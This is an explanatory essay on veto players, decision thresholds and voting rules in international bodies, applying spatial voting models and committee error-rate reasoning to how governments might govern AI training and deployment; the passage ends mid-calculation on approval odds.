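# Veto Players and Decision Thresholds in International AI Governance

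## What a veto is and how international bodies decide

A veto is the power to stop a decision that others want to take. In an international body, it usually comes from the voting rule, which sets how many members must agree for a decision to pass. These rules differ widely among the bodies where governments decide on artificial intelligence (AI). Any single country can stop a text in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, which are held under a convention with 128 parties, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported from the November conference. The UN General Assembly, which can decide by vote, appointed a 40-member scientific panel on AI in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2 with 2 abstentions, over the objection of the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

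The American delegate had asked for a recorded vote on the appointment. The Assembly held the vote, and the United States lost. In Geneva, where every decision needs consensus, the same request would have broken that consensus. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), both officials of the UN's disarmament office, explain in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* that a request for a vote is itself a formal objection.

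### Who can block, and what happens then

Political scientists call an actor a *veto player* if existing policy cannot change without that actor's agreement. Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, gives the US president, the House and the Senate as examples. The House and the Senate are collective actors, which decide by majority vote (Tsebelis, *Decision Making in Political Systems*, 1995). In the European Union, a law normally needs the agreement of both the Council, where the national governments sit, and the European Parliament. The Council is therefore a veto player, but a single government inside it often is not.

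The *status quo* is the policy in force when someone makes a proposal. Van den Bossche recounts in *In search of consensus on WTO consensus decision making* that in February 2025, 66 members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) asked to add an agreement on electronic commerce to its rulebook, and a handful of others blocked them. The status quo was the rulebook without that agreement, and it stayed in force.

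The *default outcome* is what applies if the body reaches no decision. Tsebelis concedes in a footnote that this concept is more exact than "status quo", but uses the latter because the two usually coincide. They differ when a policy has an expiry date. In January 2020, for example, the UN Security Council voted on whether to extend its authorisation for aid deliveries into Syria. If the vote had failed, the authorisation would have expired, so a veto would have ended the existing policy instead of protecting it.

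A *de facto veto* is the power to block a decision without voting, by controlling something the decision needs in order to work, such as money, chips, AI models or compliance. In 2017 a UN conference adopted a treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons by 122 votes to 1, but no nuclear-weapon state took part, and without them the treaty removes no warheads. A country that hosts the largest data centres would have the same kind of power over an international limit on AI training.

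Diplomats use the phrase "de facto veto" more loosely. In 2025, Canada complained of "de facto vetoes" in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva negotiating body that has held no substantive negotiations for more than 25 years. Those vetoes come from the consensus rule, and replacing it would remove them, but no new voting rule would make a nuclear-weapon state disarm.

### Decision thresholds

A *decision threshold* is the share or number of votes that a body needs to adopt a decision. The highest is *unanimity*, under which every member must vote in favour. Article X of the WTO's founding agreement sets a similar rule for amendments to the article on decision-making, which take effect only once all members have accepted them. Under *consensus*, a decision passes without a vote if no member formally objects. The WTO takes most of its ordinary decisions this way.

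A *qualified majority* is any decision threshold above half the votes but short of unanimity, sometimes with a second requirement. The EU Council uses one for about 80% of its legislative work, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting system*. At least 55% of member states (15 of 27) must vote in favour, and they must represent at least 65% of the EU's population.

A *blocking minority* is the smallest group that can stop a decision under a given threshold. In the EU Council, the population test alone would let three populous countries block a law. The Council of the EU's *Qualified majority* describes a safeguard that requires a blocking minority to include at least four states, so a law supported by 24 governments passes even if they represent less than 65% of the population.

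Under *weighted voting*, members hold unequal numbers of votes. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) allocates votes mainly by a formula that reflects the size of each member's economy. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough research note by a self-described non-expert, lists an 85% threshold for amending the IMF's articles and changing members' quotas. Any member or group of members with more than 15% of the votes can therefore block such a change. The United States is the only country that can do so alone, so it has a veto even though no clause grants it one by name.

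### Consensus is not unanimity

One state can stop a text under either rule, by objecting under consensus or by voting no under unanimity. The rules differ when a state does not support a text but will not oppose it. Strict unanimity requires a yes from each member, so an abstention defeats the proposal, whereas consensus requires only that nobody object. The South Centre's *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (2026) quotes the WTO's definition of consensus from a footnote to the founding agreement. The definition refers to members "present at the meeting", so an absent member does not block a decision either.

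Some bodies use a softened form of unanimity. In the EU Council, each government has a veto on sensitive matters, but an abstention does not prevent a unanimous decision. A reluctant government can therefore let a decision pass without supporting it, much as it could under consensus.

Unanimity and consensus can each occur without the other, as two UN episodes show. At a 2018 conference on the illicit trade in small arms, states adopted the final document by 98 votes to none. The vote was unanimous, but the document lacked consensus in the strict sense because two states had objected to paragraphs on ammunition and forced separate votes on them. In July 2025 a UN working group on cybersecurity adopted its final report by consensus. The United States did not block the report, but it then dissociated itself from four paragraphs.

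Much depends on the chair when a body decides by consensus. InforMEA's *Consensus*, an entry in a UN-run glossary on environmental treaties, describes the usual procedure, in which the presiding officer judges the sense of the meeting, asks whether there is consensus, and declares the matter decided if nobody formally objects. At the Cancún climate conference in 2010, however, the conference's Mexican president overruled Bolivia's express objection and declared consensus. At the final conference on the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria objected. Several delegations, including Mexico, argued that overwhelming support was enough, but the president ruled that it was not. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

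The legal commentary *What is the Meaning of “Consensus” in International Decision Making?* defends the strict reading of consensus, under which a single objection blocks a decision. If a chair may override some objections, someone has to set how many, and the body is then in effect voting. Without a set number, a chair might treat an objection from Russia or the United States differently from one by a small state. The strict reading also obliges negotiators to keep working on the objectors' concerns. Because it lets one state block a decision, the commentary supports allowing a vote when consensus fails.

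Many bodies can vote when they cannot reach consensus, but they do not always do so. The review conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, may decide by a two-thirds majority after a 48-hour delay if consensus fails. Most parties think a final document without consensus would be politically weak, so the conferences have never adopted a decision this way and in practice require consensus.

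Consensus also hides how many states oppose a text. Ebo and Prizeman note that delegations can "hide behind" the one that objects aloud, so a record of a single objector is weak evidence that only one state was opposed.

### The Security Council rule

The best-known veto is in Article 27 of the UN Charter. The Security Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten elected ones. Any nine votes can pass a procedural decision. This is a *k-of-n rule*, under which a decision passes when at least *k* of *n* members approve. The smallest group that can block a decision has *n* − *k* + 1 members, which is seven in this case.

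On everything else the Charter requires nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". The United Nations' *Voting System* explains that one negative vote from a permanent member defeats the draft, however many members support it. Any seven members can also block a draft by withholding their votes. The five permanent members cannot pass a draft by themselves, since they need four elected members to reach nine votes. One exception to the veto is that a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council deals with its peaceful settlement.

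Taken literally, "concurring votes" would require all five permanent members to vote in favour, and at the founding conference in San Francisco the future permanent members gave the impression that they meant this. *Voting on resolution 2504 (2020), on Syrian humanitarian access* (Sievers and Daws, 2020) traces the change in practice to April 1946, when the Soviet Union abstained on a draft about Spain and the Council treated the draft as adopted. Dozens of similar cases followed, and in 1971 the International Court of Justice confirmed that a permanent member has to vote against a resolution to block it. The Syrian resolution of January 2020 passed with France as the only permanent member in favour and the other four abstaining. In 1973 a resolution on a Middle East conference passed with no permanent member in favour. The members had thus turned what read as a unanimity rule among the five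 into something close to consensus, without amending the Charter.

An abstention is still not neutral in the Council, because it does nothing to help a draft reach nine votes. Its effect depends on what a rule counts:

| Rule | Needed to adopt | Smallest group that can block | Effect of an abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus (WTO) | No member present objects | One member | None |
| Strict unanimity | Every member votes in favour | One member | Blocks |
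| Unanimity in the EU Council | No government votes against | One government | Does not block |
| Qualified majority in the EU Council | 15 of 27 states with 65% of the population | 13 states, or 4 with more than 35% of the population | Same as a vote against |
| Security Council, matters of substance | 9 of 15, no permanent member against | One permanent member, or any 7 members | No veto, but does not count towards the 9 |
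| Two-thirds of members present and voting (conferences of the Arms Trade Treaty, if consensus fails) | Two votes in favour for each vote against | More than a third of those voting | Leaves the count |

### General rules and single approvals

International bodies make two kinds of decisions under these rules. Some set a general rule that applies to many actors for a long time, such as a treaty that bans a class of weapon. Others settle a single case, such as the Security Council's Syrian resolution, which authorised two border crossings, or a WTO waiver, which frees a member from one obligation. For AI, a general rule might set which models need outside testing before release. A decision on a single case would settle whether one company may start a given training run or deploy a given model.

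A veto can have opposite effects depending on whether a body is adopting a general rule or approving a specific activity. If the body deadlocks over a new rule, the rule is not adopted, and whatever it would have restricted stays lawful. If companies need the body's approval before they train a model, deadlock prevents the training from starting.

Companies make most individual decisions about AI today, choosing which models to train and when to release them within the limits of national law. Some national authorities have a say before release. China, for instance, requires security assessments and registration for certain generative AI services offered to the public. The EU comes closest to being an international approver. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model and can fine one that refuses, but providers do not need the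 Commission's permission to train or release a model.

No international body appears to approve training runs or deployments case by case. The UN's new panel will publish an annual scientific assessment, and the Geneva talks concern general rules on weapons. The literature review *International AI Institutions* covers forty-nine proposals for new bodies, including bodies to enforce standards or restrictions, and leaves open whether such institutions should decide by consensus or simple majority.

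Proposals of this sort often contain a second kind of threshold. A *compute threshold* is an amount of training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which a rule applies to an AI system. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The compute threshold determines which models a body has to deal with, while the decision threshold is how many members must agree on what to do about them. The decision threshold can also affect how easily the compute threshold is changed. If a treaty sets the compute threshold and only consensus can amend the treaty, one state can block a lower threshold long after developers have learned to build dangerous models with less computation.

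### Kinds of evidence

Formal theory can derive which changes a voting rule permits, once someone has specified what the members want. Laboratory experiments show how people behave under different voting rules, but only for small stakes. Statistical comparisons of organisations show which rules go with which results, but a correlation may reflect the founders' reasons for choosing a rule rather than the rule's effect. Histories of older bodies show how states got round a block or failed to, but the cases are few and differ from one another. The record of AI bodies is the most direct evidence but also the most limited, since it contains no vote on whether a particular training run may go ahead.

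## The spatial model: when no change can pass

Whether a reform can pass depends on the voting rule, what the members want and the policy already in force. The political scientist George Tsebelis combined these in his theory of veto players, which he set out in *Decision Making in Political Systems* and extended in his 2002 book. He built the theory to compare national governments, but it also fits an international body that decides by unanimity, because every member is a veto player.

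### Preferred policies and the winset

In the simplest version of the theory, possible policies lie along a line and each actor has one preferred policy on it, its *ideal point*. The actor likes other policies less the farther they are from that point. Suppose the status quo is at *q* and an actor's ideal point is at *p*. The actor will vote for any policy closer to *p* than *q* is, which means any policy between *q* and 2*p* − *q*, the mirror image of *q* on the other side of *p*.

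The *winset* of the status quo is the set of policies that could defeat it under a given voting rule. Under unanimity, it is the set of policies that every member prefers to the status quo. The *core* is the set of policies that no coalition can replace under the voting rule, so a status quo in the core has an empty winset.

Tsebelis uses the size of the winset to measure *policy stability*, meaning how hard it is to move far from the status quo. A large winset contains more alternatives, so one of them is more likely to meet outside constraints as well. A small winset allows only small changes, and members may not bother with those if negotiating is burdensome. Tsebelis does not treat stability as good or bad in itself, since whether people want it depends on whether they like the status quo.

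### Four states and one scale

Suppose four states have to decide how strictly to control the deployment of AI systems. Policy runs from 0 (no limits on deployment) to 100 (prior international approval for every deployment). State 20, State 35, State 60 and State 80 are named after the policies they prefer. The example assumes that a state votes for a proposal if it is indifferent between that proposal and the current policy.

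| | Accepts, if the status quo is 10 | Accepts, if the status quo is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| State 20 | 10 to 30 | 10 to 30 |
| State 35 | 10 to 60 | 30 to 40 |
| State 60 | 10 to 100 | 30 to 90 |
| State 80 | 10 to 100 | 30 to 100 |
| **Unanimity allows** | moves up to 30 | no change |
| **Three of four allows** | moves up to 60 | moves up to 40 |

With the status quo at 10, all four states want stricter rules. Under unanimity they can go no further than 30, because State 20 would rather keep 10 than accept anything higher. Under a three-of-four rule, the other three can agree without State 20 on anything up to 60, because State 35 would rather keep 10 than go beyond that.

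With the status quo at 30, State 20 wants looser rules and the other three states want stricter ones. No change can pass under unanimity, but a three-of-four majority can still move policy up to 40. An earlier agreement can create this deadlock. If the four states move policy from 10 to 30 by unanimity, State 20 will then block any further tightening under the same rule.

The unanimity core runs from 20 to 80. Anywhere in that interval, a stricter rule is worse for State 20 and a looser rule is worse for State 80. The three-of-four core runs from 35 to 60. Between those points, at most two states want stricter rules and at most two want looser ones, so neither side has three votes.

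The same reasoning applies to any *k*-of-*n* rule in which *k* is more than half of *n*. If members are ordered from lowest ideal point to highest, the core runs from the ideal point of member *n* − *k* + 1 to that of member *k*. A higher *k* widens the core at both ends. The *pivot* is the member whose vote completes the coalition for a change. It is State 20 under unanimity and State 35 under three of four. Policy can move past the pivot's ideal point by at most the distance between that point and the status quo.

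### Number, distance and cohesion

Tsebelis claims that policy stability depends on the number of veto players, the distance between them and the internal cohesion of those that are groups.

Adding a veto player can shrink the winset or leave it unchanged, but never enlarge it, because any new policy then has to satisfy one more actor. If only States 60 and 80 had to agree in the example, they could move policy from 10 to as far as 100. Adding State 35 would lower the limit to 60, and adding State 20 would lower it to 30.

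*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) illustrates the claim with the European Union. An informal agreement, the Luxembourg compromise, had made unanimity the norm among the governments in the Council. The Single European Act, which took effect in 1987, introduced qualified majority voting, and the Union passed hundreds of laws and completed its single market within five years. This fits the theory, but the governments had committed themselves to a single market in the same act, so a change in what they wanted may explain part of the result.

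Two veto players freeze every policy that lies between them, so the farther apart they are, the fewer policies can change. States at 20 and 80 freeze 60 points of the scale, while states at 35 and 60 would freeze 25.

Cohesion matters when a veto player is a group, such as a parliament. A divided group that decides by simple majority can form many different majorities, so it has more ways to agree to a change. Tsebelis models this with the *yolk*, a small circle at the centre of the group's ideal points. If the yolk has radius *r* and the status quo lies at distance *d* from its centre, every policy that a majority could prefer to the status quo lies within *d* + 2*r* of the centre. A divided group tends to have a larger yolk, which leaves more room for change.

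Under a qualified majority, however, division has the opposite effect, as Tsebelis shows in the later paper. The pivotal member is then some way from the centre, and is farther out when the members differ more. If the four states preferred 45, 48, 52 and 55, the three-of-four core would shrink from 25 points to 4. International bodies often need more than a simple majority, so disagreement among their members usually makes change harder.

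Some veto players have no effect on the winset. If States 20 and 80 both have a veto, also giving one to States 35 and 60 does not change the winset. Tsebelis calls this *absorption*, and it applies to any veto player whose ideal point lies between those of others. Suppose every existing veto player prefers some policy *x* to the status quo. Their ideal points are then all closer to *x*, so they lie on the same side of the midpoint between the two policies. A new veto player whose ideal point lies between theirs must be on that side too, and so also prefers *x*. The argument is the same with two or more issues, but a line or plane through the midpoint separates the two sides.

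Counting vetoes can therefore mislead. A body with 128 members that decides by unanimity has 128 formal vetoes, but on a single scale only the members at the two ends limit what can pass. Admitting a new member between them changes nothing, but if the status quo is at 10, admitting one that prefers 5 would block any stricter rule.

In the theory, many veto players who stand far apart guarantee stability, but having few veto players does not guarantee change, since they may be content with the status quo.

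### Who makes the proposal

The winset shows which policies could pass. Which one passes depends partly on who sets the agenda. An *agenda setter* can make a proposal that the others may accept or reject but not amend, and will choose the policy in the winset closest to its own ideal point.

In the example, with the status quo at 10, State 20 would propose 20 under either rule. Under unanimity, each of the other three would propose 30. Under three of four, State 35 would propose 35, and States 60 and 80 would both propose 60. The choice of proposer can shift the outcome by up to 10 points under unanimity and up to 40 under three of four. Tsebelis notes that the agenda setter's power falls as policy stability rises. When the winset is empty, the choice of proposer makes no difference.

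A veto gives its holder little power without control of the agenda. Tsebelis quotes the Roman historian Livy, who wrote that the tribunes of the common people would never have an equal share in government as long as they could only protest by veto.

Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, review models of take-it-or-leave-it offers, mostly between the US Congress and the president. They report a result by Primo that a veto player cannot gain by rejecting early offers and waiting for a better one if everyone knows everyone else's preferences. The proposer makes the same offer however many rounds there are, because rejecting it does not change what the veto player will finally accept.

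Agenda control also qualifies the claim about numbers. *The Role of Veto Players in Economic Reform* (Gehlbach and Malesky 2007) shows that adding a veto player can produce a larger change if all the veto players want to move in the same direction and the new one sets the agenda. If State 20 decided alone with the status quo at 10, it would choose 20. If State 80 gained a veto and the right to propose, it would propose 30, the farthest point State 20 would accept. The winset has not grown, but the new proposer picks a point farther from the status quo. Gehlbach and Malesky find support for this in economic reforms after communism. At the start of the transition, when most leaders agreed that the old system had to be replaced, countries with more veto players changed more.

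In the spatial model, several vetoes need not prevent a reform if the member that most wants it controls the agenda, and they will protect the reform once it passes. A treaty on AI could work the same way, with the strictest government drafting the text and every government able to block its repeal. The vetoes would also protect a rule that turned out to be a mistake.

### Two issues at once

Majority rule always has a stable outcome on a single scale, but it usually has none when there are two issues. *Decision Making in Political Systems* illustrates this with three legislators who set the defence and social security budgets by majority vote. Unless their ideal points lie on one straight line, some majority will prefer a different combination of budgets, whatever the status quo is.

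A second issue for an AI body might be how much computing capacity richer members must share with poorer ones, again on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose three states decide by majority. With positions written as (strictness, sharing), State A prefers (20, 20), State B prefers (80, 20) and State C prefers (50, 80). The table shows how far each of three plans is from each state's preferred position, so a lower number is better for that state.

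| | Plan 1 (40, 20) | Plan 2 (65, 50) | Plan 3 (40, 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 20 | 54 | 40 |
| State B | 40 | 34 | 53 |
| State C | 61 | 34 | 27 |

States B and C prefer Plan 2 to Plan 1, States A and C prefer Plan 3 to Plan 2, and States A and B prefer Plan 1 to Plan 3. Under majority rule, the body could therefore move from Plan 1 to Plan 2 to Plan 3 and back to Plan 1. Under unanimity, each of the three plans is in the core, so whichever came first would stay.

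McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that such cycles generally extend to almost the whole policy space. A chain of majority votes can lead from nearly any policy to nearly any other, so someone who controls the order of votes could in principle steer the body almost anywhere.

The winset lies within *d* + 2*r* of the centre, so a single vote can move policy at most 2*r* farther out, and *r*, the radius of the yolk, is usually small when there are many voters. Reaching an extreme policy could therefore take many votes, and the members who lost along the way would have good reason to block further moves.

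A higher threshold can restore stability. The four states of the earlier example would still have a stable point under a three-of-four rule if sharing became a second issue. When their ideal points form a four-sided figure with no corner pointing inwards, the stable point is where the diagonals cross. Any move away from it brings policy closer to at most one end of each diagonal, so at most two states gain. The core, which was an interval with one issue, is a single point with two.

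### Can anyone measure what states want?

The example gives the states' preferences, but researchers who study real governments have to estimate them. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, doubts that they do this well. Nobody can observe a preference directly, so researchers infer it from behaviour, often the same behaviour they want to explain. If the only evidence that a state preferred the status quo is that it blocked a proposal, that preference cannot explain why it blocked the proposal. With enough freedom in assigning preferences to states, a researcher can construct a veto explanation for almost any outcome.

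Ganghof also points out that actors mostly care about results, such as economic growth, and favour the policies they believe will produce them. Those beliefs can change quickly. After the United States cut its tax rates in 1986, Labour governments in Australia and New Zealand made large cuts too, and Tsebelis argued that having few veto players had let them adapt. Ganghof objects that this does not explain why left-wing parties wanted the cuts. The likelier reason is that finance ministers everywhere had changed their minds about what tax rates would do. If so, the veto players within each country may also have come to agree, and their number would hardly have mattered. A serious accident with an AI system could similarly move several governments' ideal points at once while the voting rule stayed the same.

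It can also be unclear who the veto players are. A treaty lists the states that may vote, but not those with a de facto veto or the national parliaments that must ratify the result. Jahn (2013), in *The Veto Player Approach in Macro-Comparative Politics*, finds that researchers measure veto players and their preferences too crudely. Ganghof doubts that existing statistical tests could refute veto player theory, because researchers would blame a failed prediction on their measure of preferences. On this view, it is more a coherent framework than a testable theory.

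One reply is to separate the pure theory from its application and testing, as Ganghof and Schulze (2015) do in *Vetospieler und Institutionen*. The assumptions imply that State 20 blocks any move up from 30 under unanimity, so no data could refute that result. Evidence is needed to show that some real government resembles State 20. Tsebelis adds that predicting stability takes less information than predicting outcomes. We can conclude that unanimity will block stricter rules if we know that one member likes the present rules or wants looser ones, even without knowing its exact position.

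That reply works best when governments have stated their positions openly and have little reason to mislead. It works less well in bodies where one state's objection hides the views of others, as often happens under consensus.

### Payments, package deals and unused vetoes

Governments in the European Union support many proposals that the spatial model predicts they would block. König and Junge (2009), in *Why Don't Veto Players Use Their Power?*, ask why governments with a veto usually support the European Commission's proposals even when their own position lies closer to the status quo than to the proposal. Rejections stayed rare even after new member states added to the number of veto players.

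Vetoes are sometimes absent because proposers anticipate them. Cameron and McCarty show that if everyone knows everyone's preferences, no veto occurs, because a sensible proposer offers only what will pass. The power to veto still changes the result. Under unanimity with the status quo at 10, State 80 proposes 30 instead of 80, so State 20 never has to object. The number of vetoes is therefore a poor measure of how much power the veto gives. Vetoes become likely only when the proposer is unsure what the others will accept and their preferences are far apart.

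This does not explain why a government would support a proposal it likes less than the status quo. One possible reason is that others have paid for its vote. Suppose each point on the scale is worth the same amount of money to every state. Moving from 30 to 40 leaves State 20 ten points worse off and State 35 equally well off, while States 60 and 80 gain ten points each. States 60 and 80 could pay State 20 the value of twelve points and still come out ahead. The total distance from the four ideal points is lowest between 35 and 60, so payments from the stricter states could bring a body that needs unanimity to the same interval as the three-of-four core.

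Tsebelis leaves such deals out on purpose. He accepts that they happen, but argues that including them would make almost every outcome acceptable and systematic analysis impossible. That is a good reason to keep the model simple, but it does not show that such deals are rare. Ganghof notes that leaving them out matters a great deal, since even many veto players could easily agree if each cared most about a different issue. However, a promise of compensation has to be credible, and a state that expects compensation has a reason to exaggerate its objections.

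A package deal can break a deadlock even without payments. Suppose the status quo is 30 on strictness and 0 on sharing, and all four states would like sharing at 40. A proposer who offers strictness of 60 and sharing of 40 as a single package will win every vote. State 20 ends up 40 points from its ideal combination, compared with 41 under the status quo. This works only if the proposer can keep the two issues together, because with a separate vote on sharing, State 20 would accept the sharing and keep strictness at 30.

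Negotiators can also rewrite a proposal to meet a particular objection. For instance, an exemption for one reluctant government may be a small concession for the supporters and remove that government's reason to vote no. Warntjen (2017) argues that such rewriting helps explain why the EU passes so much legislation despite a high decision threshold and members with diverse preferences.

Ganghof suggests adding a *sacrifice ratio* to the model. This is the largest distance from its ideal point that an actor will accept, divided by the status quo's distance from that point. Tsebelis in effect sets the ratio at 1, so that an actor accepts any gain, however small. An opposition party that profits from the government's failures may have a ratio below 1, and a junior coalition partner that wants to stay in office may have one above 1.

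Governments in an international body may differ in the same way. With the status quo at 10 and a ratio of 0.6, State 20 would accept nothing stricter than 26. With the status quo at 30 and a ratio of 1.5, it would accept 35, and the deadlock under unanimity would end. Whether a state gains or loses at home by being seen to obstruct can therefore matter as much as its view of the policy. But the ratio is at least as hard to measure as the ideal point, and researchers have one more number to adjust after the fact.

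The other members may also be able to go ahead on their own. In *Veto Power*, Slapin (2011) argues that veto rights are a real source of power only when members are extremely unlikely to leave the organisation. Small European states have at times used their vetoes to override larger neighbours, who were not going to leave the Union over it. If States 35, 60 and 80 could easily set up a body of their own, State 20's veto would protect little more than its own policy. They would find it harder to leave out a state that also had a de facto veto.

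### When reform stalls

In the single-scale model, reform under a *k*-of-*n* rule is impossible exactly when fewer than *k* members want stricter rules than the present ones and fewer than *k* want looser ones. Under unanimity, reform is impossible if one member wants stricter rules and another wants looser ones, or if any member is content with the present rules. The next table starts from the status quo of 30 and changes one thing at a time.

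| What changes | Strictest rule under unanimity | Strictest rule under three of four |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 (no change) | 40 |
| State 80 now prefers 95 | 30 (no change) | 40 |
| State 20 now prefers 28 | 30 (no change) | 40 |
| State 20 now prefers 45 | 40 | 60 |
| All four prefer rules 15 points stricter | 40 | 70 |
| The present rule expires, leaving no limits (0) | 40 | 70 |
| State 80 votes against everything | 30 (no change) | 30 (no change) |

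Under unanimity, a government that already wants strict rules does not change the outcome by wanting stricter ones. A small shift in the most reluctant state's position also has no effect, because that state must prefer something above 30 before any change can pass. Campaigns for stricter rules therefore achieve most in this pivotal state, where they are least welcome.

An expiry date helps because it changes the default outcome. If the body fails to agree in time, policy falls to 0, which all four states like less than the rule they had. State 20 would rather accept 40 than see all limits disappear, but the stricter states also risk losing those limits.

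The last row shows how a permanent objector raises the threshold for everyone else. Tsebelis describes this effect in parliaments where one party votes against every bill. If one of six equal parties always votes no, a majority of four out of six requires the votes of four of the other five. Absence has the same effect when a rule requires a fixed number of votes. If a decision needs the votes of more than half of all members and a third stay away, about three-quarters of those present must vote in favour.

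Reform can also stall when the winset is small but not empty. With the status quo at 18, unanimity would allow a move to 22, but four governments may not think a four-point change justifies a conference. *Decision Making in Political Systems* adapts a remark by the political scientist V. O. Key to make the point that the potential for change is necessary for change but does not guarantee it.

A lower decision threshold would end the stall at 30 in the example, since three of the four states could then move to 40. But if the body can change the threshold only by unanimity, State 20 has the same reason to vote against lowering it.

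## Setting the threshold for approval: errors, costs and the default

State 20 would vote against a lower threshold because it knows which votes it would lose afterwards. Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in "A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions", a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, ask what threshold a member would choose if it did not know which votes it would lose.

### Two costs that move in opposite directions

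Buchanan and Tullock add up two costs that a member expects under any voting rule. *External costs* come from decisions that others make against the member's interests. They fall as the threshold rises, since fewer decisions can pass without that member, and reach zero under unanimity. *Decision-making costs* are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise with the threshold.

Decision-making costs rise most steeply near unanimity. Under a low threshold, supporters can turn to someone else if one member asks too much for its vote. Under unanimity they need every member, so each one can hold out for most of the gain from the agreement. Buchanan and Tullock count the agreements that never happen as part of the cost.

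The next table illustrates the two curves with invented numbers for a body of ten states. If *k* states must agree, external costs are (10 − *k*)² and decision-making costs are 100/(11 − *k*).

| States that must agree | External costs | Decision-making costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49 | 13 | 62 |
| 5 | 25 | 17 | 42 |
| 7 | 9 | 25 | 34 |
| 8 | 4 | 33 | 37 |
| 9 | 1 | 50 | 51 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

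In this example, total costs are lowest when seven of ten members must agree. If losing a vote did twice as much harm, the lowest-cost threshold would be eight. Buchanan and Tullock expect members to want higher thresholds for decisions that can take away established rights and lower ones for ordinary business, so one body should normally have several thresholds. An AI body might let six states update a testing standard but require nine to close a company's data centre. The argument gives no reason to prefer a simple majority over any other threshold.

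A member also has to compare the total with the cost of having no collective decision. If it expects to lose 60 when every state does as it likes, the body is worth joining under any threshold from four to nine. Under unanimity it would be better off without the body, because bargaining would cost it more than 60. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter of the same book, points out that a single decider would be the most efficient rule if only decision-making costs mattered.

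The argument holds only if members cannot tell which side of future votes they will be on. Buchanan and Tullock say it has little relevance to a society with permanent blocs, one of which already has the advantage when the group writes its rules. This seriously limits how well the argument applies to AI, because the governments that host the leading developers know who they are, and each can guess which proposals it would want to stop.

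Unanimity also protects members only against the group's decisions, not against what other members do on their own. A state that fears a neighbour's AI system gains no protection from unanimity, because the neighbour can veto any restriction on that system.

### Why mixed groups choose higher thresholds

Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, apply a similar trade-off to states and call the cost of losing votes the *exploitation cost*. According to Forethought's summary, they predict that groups of similar states will choose lower thresholds, as will states that give more weight to the future, which tend to be richer. An organisation of rich states should therefore have a lower threshold than one of poor states or a mixture of the two.

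When states want roughly the same things, a member rarely loses much in a vote. In a mixed group, some states gain more from collective decisions or lose more from bad ones, and those with the most to lose want a higher threshold before they join. For AI, this suggests that a small group of allies could accept majority voting more easily than a body containing both the United States and China, although the mixed body's rules would cover more of the world's developers.

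States can also limit the harm from being outvoted by keeping the right to leave. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied organisations founded between 1945 and 2014 and found exit clauses more often in those that use majority or weighted voting than in those that need unanimity. They interpret the clauses as insurance for weaker states. In an AI body, an exit clause could defeat the purpose of requiring approval, since a state might leave when the body refused to approve a system built by one of its companies.

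Posner and Sykes find all the existing systems unsatisfactory, which they attribute to the difficulty of designing a rule that is efficient and also protects members' legitimate interests. They argue that *quadratic voting* would solve this in theory. Members would buy votes, paying a total that rises with the square of the number bought, so a state that cares ten times as much could outvote several that care a little, but would have to pay heavily to do so. They do not expect anyone to adopt it soon.

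### A committee can make two mistakes

The disagreements discussed so far arise because members want different things. Members who want the same thing can also disagree if some misread the evidence. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) studies this case. Its committee members judge whether a project is good or bad, and each is sometimes wrong, so the committee can approve a bad project or reject a good one.

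Suppose *n* reviewers vote on an AI system and it needs at least *k* approvals. If each reviewer approves with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that the system passes is

P(pass) = Σ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose *j* reviewers from *n*. The value of *p* should be high for a safe system and low for an unsafe one.

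If five reviewers are each independently wrong 20% of the time, each approves a safe system with probability *p* = 0.8 and an unsafe one with *p* = 0.2. When three approvals are needed, an unsafe system passes if three, four or five reviewers are wrong. The probability of this is 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵, or about 5.8%.

| Approvals needed, out of five | Unsafe systems that pass | Safe systems that fail |
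|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 26% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 67% |

Each additional approval required makes wrongful approvals less likely and wrongful rejections more likely. The reviewers are the same in every row, so a higher threshold makes the committee less likely to approve but no better informed.

The 20% error rate is only an illustration, and the results depend heavily on it. If each reviewer were wrong 40% of the time, a five-member panel deciding by majority would pass 32% of unsafe systems, while one requiring unanimity would pass 1% but block 92% of safe ones. Reviewers may also make one kind of error more often than the other. If they miss danger 40% of the time but raise false alarms only 5% of the time, a panel requiring four approvals would pass 8.7% of unsafe systems and block 2.3% of safe ones. Sah and Stiglitz prove that the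 best threshold is above a majority if members are more likely to accept a bad project than to reject a good one and an unscreened project would lose money on average.

### How much harm justifies unanimity

The right threshold depends on how many submitted systems are unsafe and how bad each mistake is. Suppose nine in ten are safe, so the odds that a system is safe start at 9 to 1. With 20% error rates, each approval multiplies those odds by four, and each rejection divides them by four. The odds rise to 36 to 1 after three approvals and two rejections, 576 to 1 after four approvals and one rejection, and 9,216 to 1 after five approvals.

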